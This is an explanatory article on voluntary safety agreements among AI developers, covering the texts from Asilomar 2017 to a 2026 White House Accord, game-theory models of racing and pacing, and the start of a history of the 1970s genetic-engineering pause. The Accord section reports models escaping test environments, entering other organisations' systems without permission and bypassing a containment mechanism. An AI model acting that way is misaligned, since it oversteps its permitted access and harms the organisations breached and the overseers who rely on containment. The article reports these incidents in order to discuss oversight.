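# Rules of conduct between AI developers: how rivals can cooperate with each other and with policymakers, and what earlier scientific communities show

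## What rules of conduct between AI developers are, and which ones exist

Rules of conduct between AI developers are shared expectations about how companies that build advanced AI should treat one another, deal with governments and run their own laboratories. They cover, for example, which dangers a company tells its rivals about, what it shows officials before a release, and when it gives up on a system it cannot make safe. Researchers and companies have written several sets of these rules since 2017. The most recent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six American companies and President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026.

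Most of the rules concern frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Social scientists call such a rule a norm, meaning that members of a group expect certain behaviour of each other and enforce it through approval or disapproval, not the law. A code of conduct is a written set of such rules that named parties say they will follow. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep. An industry practises self-regulation when it writes, monitors and enforces rules for its own members.

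### Norms, policies, standards, contracts and laws

Several other things look like rules of conduct and often appear in the same documents. They differ in who can change them and what happens to anyone who ignores them.

A company's own policy binds only that company, which can rewrite it. The companies that signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul all promised to publish a safety framework. That promise is a rule of conduct because they all made it, but each framework is the policy of the company that wrote it.

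A technical standard specifies how to do a task so that different people do it the same way and can compare results. One example is AIUC-1, a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Following a standard is voluntary unless a rule, contract or law requires it.

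A contract binds the parties who made it, and a court will enforce it. If a developer hires an outside evaluator to test a model, their agreement on fees, access and confidentiality is a contract, and the evaluator can sue for its fee. A rival may have hired its own evaluator because both companies had promised to hire one, but it has no contract with the first developer and so can't sue for breach of contract.

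A law applies to everyone in its jurisdiction, including companies that never agreed to it. The European Union's AI Act is an example. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the EU has postponed parts of the act, while the US federal government has taken a voluntary approach.

A rule can move from one of these kinds to another. Companies made their 2023 promises to the White House on the understanding that regulation would eventually replace them, and the signatories of the 2026 Accord wrote that it might one day make sense to turn its terms into law. A rule of conduct can serve as a first draft of a law or as a way to delay one, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the wording alone.

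### Cooperating on safety while competing for customers

Companies can follow a common safety rule and still compete for customers. Conn (2017) writes in *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* that rivals across industries commonly work together on standards, regulation and safety practice because working separately duplicates costs, though each still aims to be first with the next product. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggests airlines as a model. An airline succeeds by being on time and not crashing, but airlines still compete hard on fares and routes.

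Care takes time, and in AI a few months can matter a great deal. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene describes this problem in terms of private and public good. A company that cuts corners on safety improves its own chance of winning by making harm to everybody more likely. Breaking a shared rule to gain an advantage over those who keep it is defection. A company that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself is a free rider. Conn also quotes Elon Musk on how a company sees the race: if a competitor races and you don't, "they will crush you".

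In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in an open statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and public institutions can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September. Huamani and Chan found that each lab's proposal depended on the others joining in and, to some extent, on government regulation, although in theory any of the labs could have slowed down alone that day. A rule of conduct is meant to help with this problem by giving a company some reason to expect that its rivals will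 accept the same restraint.

### The Asilomar AI Principles, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought academics and industry leaders to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. The organisers surveyed the participants beforehand, revised a draft list, had small groups argue over the wording, and then polled everyone on every version. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

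Three of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover how AI developers should deal with each other or with government. AI researchers and policymakers should have a "constructive and healthy exchange" (Principle 3). Researchers and developers should foster cooperation, trust and transparency (Principle 4, on research culture). Teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" (Principle 5, on race avoidance).

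These principles are hard to disagree with, but it is also hard to say what a company would have to do to comply with them. A 90% threshold probably favours vague wording. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, told Conn that he loved the sentiment but that the next sentence should give him a next step. Susan Craw, a professor at Robert Gordon University, thought the research culture principle might work better in universities than in companies, where competitive advantage matters more. Greene wanted people to commit themselves "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". That seems a fair defence of vague principles in 2017, but it is weaker once people have that incentive.

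### The White House commitments, 2023

The next text came from companies in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The White House published them in full in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

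The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having staff and outsiders attack them to find weaknesses. They would focus particularly on biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to control physical equipment or copy itself. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model. They would reward outsiders who found flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each significant new model could and could not do. Finally, they promised to research societal risks such as bias and to work on problems like climate change and cancer.

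Only the second of the eight deals directly with relations between rivals. Under it, the companies would "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also committed to set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards. The commitment to share information is much weaker than the one on the forum, because a company can claim to "work toward" sharing after holding a single meeting.

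Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it means the date of release, a company whose new models are always slightly less powerful than the leader's is never covered. The commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

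### The Seoul commitments, 2024

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was wider than the American one of the year before and included Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

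*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, introduced risk thresholds. Under the commitments, a company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds in advance at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and gives concrete examples. It explains what safeguards would keep the risk below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches them. If no safeguard can reduce the risk enough, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

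This is potentially the most demanding promise in the four texts, because keeping it could mean abandoning a product. But each company chooses its own thresholds. The commitment calls for input from "trusted actors", including home governments where appropriate, but gives no one a veto. Two companies could therefore both keep the commitment fully and stop at very different levels of danger. Companies may also change their approach later if they publicly explain the change.

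The companies promised to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026

The 2026 Accord's name uses "super intelligence", the president's preferred term, to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The document is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to a news agency report in Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

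Six company leaders signed it. Five came from companies that build frontier models: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The sixth was Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, best known for the chips on which the others train their models. Other AI chiefs met Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets of company commitments, did not sign, nor did any company from outside the United States.

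The signatories began from the position that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each of them then undertook to put in place four layers of control:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack into or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways.
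2. An internal checking team. Its staff make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that somebody fixes whatever problems they find.
3. An external auditor or evaluator, independent of the company, who makes a separate assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and it too must see that the company fixes the problems.

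Recent incidents prompted the clause about hacking. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. Deutscher points out that the companies already had several of the Accord's practices in place when they signed, but such guardrails sometimes fail. In August, OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind a breach at the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed the mechanism meant to keep it off the web. This is a decent argument for the outer three layers, since the people who built a control are badly placed to notice that it doesn't work.

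The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices as models improve. Company leaders had already proposed a common framework for setting standards to the G7 governments that summer, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

The Accord has no legal force. It creates no new regulatory requirements, Mascellino notes, and Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Opinions differed on whether that was enough. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Zuckerberg also spoke of a start, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Wheeler (2026) objects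 more sharply in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Accord's terms support his argument, since an auditor can confirm that controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do.

The text also doesn't commit anyone to slow down in any of its four layers. The leaders of the biggest labs signed it seventeen days after their labs had endorsed a slower pace.

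### Three kinds of duty

The promises in these texts fall into duties to competitors, duties to policymakers, and restraint in one's own work. The last covers whatever a developer does or refrains from doing internally. Some promises fit more than one category, such as a promise to publish a report on a new model, which informs both competitors and policymakers.

| Text | Duties to competitors | Duties to policymakers | Restraint in one's own work |
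|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Cooperate so that teams do not cut corners on safety | Keep up a healthy exchange | Make AI systems safe and secure throughout their working life |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Work toward sharing information on dangers; set up or join a forum on standards | Work toward sharing the same information; publish reports on new models | Red-team major releases; protect unreleased weights |
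| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Work toward information sharing; contribute to best practice | Share details too sensitive to publish, as appropriate | Set risk thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model that safeguards cannot keep below them |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Meet regularly to write standards | None stated | Run the four layers of control |

The last row has no entry for policymakers because the auditors report to the company's board and the Accord contains no promise to pass their findings to the government. A company can therefore comply fully with the Accord without telling officials anything. The Accord may omit such a promise partly because a separate channel already existed. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes an executive order Trump signed in June 2026, which included a voluntary scheme for government review of certain frontier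 models before release.

None of the four texts contains a moratorium, which is an agreed temporary halt to a stated kind of work. They also don't require companies to file incident reports, which are formal notices to an authority or industry body that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Both devices are familiar from other fields.

### Questions to ask of any such rule

Whom a rule binds depends on its scope clause as well as its signatories, because the clause can exempt a signatory's models, as the one from 2023 might. It also matters which developers did not sign. If the strongest free rider is outside the group, the members bear the burden of restraint and may get little safety in return.

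Commitments vary in how precisely they state what a company must do. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework before a particular summit. Because that promise specifies a document and a deadline, anyone with internet access could check whether a company kept it. The same companies also affirmed that they would "work toward information sharing", but it is difficult to imagine what evidence would show that one of them had broken this commitment.

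A developer has less reason to keep a rule if it cannot see whether its rivals are keeping it. The Seoul commitments state that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but much of the evidence is inside the company. Under the Accord, the checking team, the auditor and a few directors could see that a control had failed, but rivals and the public would learn of it only if one of these people disclosed it or the damage became visible.

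None of the four texts includes a penalty for a breach, so any consequences have to come from customers, employees, reporters, or a legislature that decides to act. How far such pressure has made companies keep their commitments has to be judged from their conduct. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not say who might sit on it.

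## Working out whether rivals would keep a rule

Before signing a rule of conduct, a company can estimate whether its rivals would have a reason to keep it. A simple method comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The company writes down what each party would gain or lose if both keep the rule, if only one does, and if neither does. It then estimates how much each party cares about the future and how quickly a breach would come to light. These estimates will be rough, but they can show whether the draft rule needs a penalty, a faster way to detect breaches, or just more trust between the parties.

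### One round between two companies

Suppose two developers, A and B, are considering a rule that neither will release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it for six weeks. The payoffs below are hypothetical and represent everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and the chance of a serious accident.

| | B complies | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
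| A breaks the rule | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A company that skips the tests while its rival waits reaches customers six weeks early and gets 5. If both skip them, neither gains a lead and both run a higher risk of an accident, so each gets only 1.

A does better by breaking the rule whether B complies (5 against 3) or breaks it too (1 against 0). B is in the same position, so both skip the tests and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a common explanation of why no lab wants to slow down alone, for instance in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't help, because a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs.

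### Repeated rounds and hidden breaches

Developers release models repeatedly, so a company that breaks a rule on one release faces its rival again on the next. Suppose each company follows the rule until the other breaks it, and then breaks it on every later release. This strategy is called a grim trigger. Let w be the weight a company puts on the next release, so that a payoff of 1 at the next release is worth w today, and a payoff of 1 at the release after that is worth w².

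Complying forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w). Breaking the rule brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, so w must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A company that values the next round at least half as much as this one has a selfish reason to wait for the tests.

This assumes that B notices the breach before the next round. If the breach stays hidden for four rounds, A gets 5 in each round before B responds. A then does at least as well by complying only if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w⁴) + w⁴, so w⁴ must be at least 0.5 and w at least about 0.84. If the breach stays hidden for eight rounds, w must be at least about 0.92. A rule about something rivals can see, such as publishing a safety report, therefore passes the test more easily than a rule about how a company trains its models internally. Audits can help by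 exposing breaches sooner.

Companies can also vary how fast they develop AI, which the example leaves out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid that risk by pacing, which means keeping level with safety knowledge.

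The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the risk of disaster from racing, suitably averaged, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing isn't stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. Between these two thresholds, racing and pacing are both stable.

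With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. For a risk of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh calculated that a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow if it slows down until its rival catches up while the rival races throughout, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. This small difference is enough to make the leader race, although both firms would earn more if both paced.

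Fudenberg and Koh also looked at hidden progress. If a firm's internal models become public only after a delay, the firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

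### How long the companies expect to compete

The weight w depends on a company's patience and on the chance that there will be a comparable next round. A company that cares about future rounds as much as the present one, but sees a 30% chance in each round that somebody wins the race for good, has a weight of 0.7. That is enough for it to keep the rule if breaches show at once, but not if they stay hidden for four rounds. If it thinks the chance is 60%, its weight falls to 0.4 and it breaks the rule even if breaches show at once. A belief that the race will soon be won can therefore undermine a rule, even if the belief is false.

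Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that very rapid progress would make responsible development more like a game with a single round. If progress came in a sudden leap, one company might be years ahead of the others and have little to fear from their retaliation. But they also consider a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead with no finishing line. Companies in such a race deal with each other repeatedly, so they have more reason to protect an agreement that works.

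Being first may also be worth less than companies think. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants can build on the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait for clearer regulation. Evidence that late entrants do well would make a short lead less tempting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research also helps, because firms that advance no faster than that research give up less growth.

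A fixed end date weakens a rule from the start. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both companies break the rule. If both foresee this, they have no reason to comply in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The 2023 White House commitments avoided this problem, perhaps by accident, because they were to last until regulation took effect, and nobody knew when that might be.

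### When the problem becomes one of trust

Suppose the reward for breaking the rule alone falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because large customers refuse to buy models released without the tests. The other payoffs stay the same. If A thinks that B will comply with probability p, complying is worth 3p to A, and breaking the rule is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A complies if 3p ≥ 1 + p, which requires p to be at least 0.5. When the reward was 5, no value of p was high enough to make A comply in a single round.

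This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Each company would rather keep the rule if the other does, but would rather break it than be the only one to keep it. The situation is stable whether both keep the rule or both break it, so what they expect of each other can decide which happens. A public promise can work even without a penalty, if others believe it.

Repetition has a similar effect on the original payoffs, as Askell and colleagues observe. If the weight is 0.8 and each company either uses the grim trigger or always breaks the rule, two companies that use the grim trigger get 15 each over time. If only one uses it, that company gets 4 and its rival gets 9. If both always break the rule, they get 5 each. A company should therefore choose the grim trigger if it thinks there is at least a one in seven chance that its rival has done so, which means that repetition greatly reduces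 the need for trust but doesn't remove it.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell which game AI companies are in from what their executives say. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two AI chiefs speaking in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Players in an assurance game would have these preferences, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe it would stop, because it gains whenever they stop. Accepting a heavy penalty for a breach would be better evidence than a statement.

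*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops can't restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. At low levels of trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. At high levels, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh found that at intermediate trust, better transparency can destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and restore it only when detection becomes faster still. Starting every party's duties on the same date, with a way to confirm that they have begun, might reduce the temptation to wait.

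There is some experimental evidence that people pay more attention to their rivals than to the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a repeated race. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

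The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a further analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so or when they were falling behind. Those whose first choice was unsafe were more likely to make unsafe choices later.

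This further analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a successful test of a prediction. The participants weren't running AI companies, and the risks they took fell on themselves, not on the public. Still, the results fit the assurance game fairly well and suggest that the first few releases under a new rule matter a lot, because one early breach could persuade the other developers that a rival won't comply.

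### Five factors and four strategies

Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued that companies that want safe products might still underinvest in safety. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators punish a company for dangerous products. These pressures are weaker in AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is, regulators know less than developers, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Competition makes this worse, because when one company cuts its safety work to go faster, its rivals can expect to fall behind and so have a reason to cut theirs.

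Cooperation here means keeping investment in safety at an acceptable level. Five factors make it more likely. The table applies each to the assurance game above, where a company needs at least 50% confidence that its rival will comply.

| Factor | What it means | Change in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Companies expect others to comply | Actual confidence rises | 50%, but easier to reach |
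| Shared upside | Both gain more when both comply | 3 becomes 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | A company loses less by complying alone | 0 becomes 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | A company gains less by breaking the rule alone | 2 becomes 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Both do worse when both break the rule | 1 becomes 0.5 | 33% |

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives examples from other industries. Electronics makers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a firm that switched had little to fear from one that didn't (low exposure). A maker of USB connectors gains little by ignoring the standard, since its product won't fit most devices (low advantage).

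Warnings about a shared disaster encourage a company to comply only if it thinks its own restraint will make the disaster less likely. If a reckless rival could cause the same disaster alone, the risk lowers the payoff for complying alone as well as the payoff for both breaking the rule. In the example, lowering the payoff for both breaking the rule from 1 to 0.5, and the payoff for complying alone from 0 to −0.5, leaves the confidence needed to comply at 50%.

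Askell and colleagues derive four strategies from the factors:

1. Correct mistaken beliefs about the risks and about how far companies' interests conflict. Companies that share a concern need to know that they share it.
2. Work together on research problems such as safety methods, common benchmarks and defences against misuse. This produces useful results and shows each company what the others are working on.
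3. Open more of the development process to outside scrutiny, for example by explaining release decisions or letting visitors into the laboratory.
4. Reward high safety standards and penalise low ones. The means include public praise or criticism, legal penalties, and early access to new computing hardware.

They recommend that companies become more open in small steps, each side taking a turn, because a company then has less to gain by cheating at any one step. This is probably the most useful advice for someone drafting a rule. Two companies that don't trust each other could begin by exchanging summaries of completed tests, and share plans for future models only after that has worked. The other strategies are sensible but general. Improving companies' beliefs won't be enough if the reward for being the only one to break the rule really is 5.

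### When knowing more about rivals raises the danger

Openness can also backfire. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of a race that one team wins, once, by completing a powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
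3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s, and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

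The next step is to find the model's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. Suppose first that no team knows any capabilities, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team has a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, its lower safety makes disaster more likely. The expected gain and expected loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. Safety is therefore lower when there are more teams or more enmity between them.

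When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks because they need those risks to win. When all capabilities are public, the danger depends on the leader's margin over the second team and on the enmity between teams. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by more than that margin. It stops trying when the leader's safety level equals the margin divided by the enmity, because winning at such low safety would be no better for it than letting the leader win. With a margin of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

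Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| μ | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on how hostile the teams are and how much skill matters. Public knowledge is more dangerous in the bottom two rows because a leader with a close rival knows that it must take risks to stay ahead. Public knowledge is safer in the second row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less.

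The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, with states as the players. When information is public, states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, but states that discover a narrow gap cut safety drastically. Overall, public information is less risky than private information unless small leads nearly always decide the race.

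Transparency rules can require companies to reveal how capable their models are or whether they are keeping their promises. *Racing to the Precipice* argues for secrecy about capabilities, but its argument gives no reason to hide whether a company has run the tests it promised. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

The case for secrecy weakens, even for capabilities, once companies have agreed to pace themselves. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how hard to race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can respond to each other over time, and early news of a rival's progress makes cheating less attractive. As a compromise, companies could give their capability results to an outside evaluator, which would tell members whether each company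 had stayed within the agreed limit but not who was ahead.

### Voluntary commitments and the companies that refuse them

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a population of developers who can sign a safety agreement or stay out, and who tend to copy whichever strategy does best. Unsafe developers move faster but may lose everything in a setback. Developers who sign and then cheat can receive a penalty that slows them down, while those who never signed are not penalised.

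If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, developers in the model face a dilemma when the chance of a setback is between about 33% and 78%. In that range they would do better as a group by working safely, but competition pushes them towards unsafe work. Commitments help most in the lower part of the range, where the most successful strategy is to sign, behave safely towards other signatories and punish those who cheat. If punishment harms the punisher too much compared with the cheat, some developers sign the agreement and ignore it. The lack of penalties in AI developers' existing agreements is therefore a weakness.

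In the model, the successful signatories also behave unsafely towards anyone who refuses to sign. This protects them from being undercut, but each refusal then leads to more unsafe work. The model also counts only the developers' own gains and losses. Han and colleagues therefore leave out harm to the public, the main reason for safety rules, when they describe risk-taking as collectively preferable at low risk.

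### Where the estimates can go wrong

The people in a company don't all want the same things. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers to study a pessimistic case, but they don't find this assumption plausible, because companies are made up of people who care what their products do. They also say that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted tools for slowing AI development, while their employers went on competing. A sales team and a safety team may have quite different incentives, so whether a rival keeps a rule may depend on who there makes the decision. A company can also break a rule by mistake, because it failed to foresee a danger.

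Nobody knows the payoffs, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Two companies may then disagree about whether a release broke the rule. It helps to try a range of payoffs. If the reward for breaking the rule alone is 4 instead of 5, the weight on the next round has to be at least 0.33, and if it is 9, at least 0.75. A rule that rivals would keep only under the optimistic numbers needs a stronger penalty or a quicker check.

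Most of these models also assume two equal players, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as standard for such races. Real rules leave some developers outside. Suppose an outsider takes business worth 1 from each company that complies, so that the payoff when both comply falls from 3 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. The weight each company must give to future payoffs for the agreement to hold then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the outsider takes 2, the companies gain no more when both comply than when both break the rule, and the agreement fails however patient they are. Axios reported that American labs and policymakers feared a similar problem with China, whose freely downloadable models were catching up.

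Governments can also change the payoffs, sometimes in ways that discourage caution. A penalty that works on a company may do little if its government wants it to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state isn't very capable.

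Rivals may also need different terms if some are ahead of others. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leading state shares other technical discoveries in return. The paper says states can sometimes sustain such a pact without outside enforcement. Companies could similarly offer safety research or testing tools to newcomers that sign an agreement. The offer would have to be worth at least as much to a newcomer as the business it could win by staying out.

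## Calling a pause and agreeing rules: the genetic engineers of 1973 to 1976

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off some of the most promising experiments in their field. They had no power to make rival laboratories comply, yet by most accounts every laboratory did. Two years later the field had detailed safety rules, which its main funder enforced. People who want a pause in AI research often point to this case. The biologists' early choices made the later ones easier.

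Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, such as a virus and a bacterium. When they put it into a living cell, the cell copies the new genes each time it divides and may make whatever those genes encode.

### From a private worry to a public letter, 1971 to 1973

The first worry concerned a single experiment on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals. Janet Mertz, a doctoral student working on the virus with the Stanford University biochemist Paul Berg, proposed to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) dates the first objections to the summer of 1971. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory feared that bacteria carrying tumour genes might infect laboratory workers. Berg consulted colleagues and held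 off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

*Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes a similar problem faced by Andrew Lewis at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Lewis had combined SV40 with a human virus, and other researchers were asking for samples. Scientific courtesy required him to share them once he had published his results, but he wanted to supply only laboratories that could handle them safely. In November 1972 he asked the institute's director for guidance, and the director agreed that he should limit distribution.

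Decisions like these bound only the people who made them, and the technique was getting easier. In June 1973, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco described a method that could join DNA from any two organisms. The participants discussed the hazards and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. In the letter, Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the conference, reported that a majority thought some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested that the academy set up a study committee. The letter gives the conference dates as 11–15 June, although some later chronologies put it in July.

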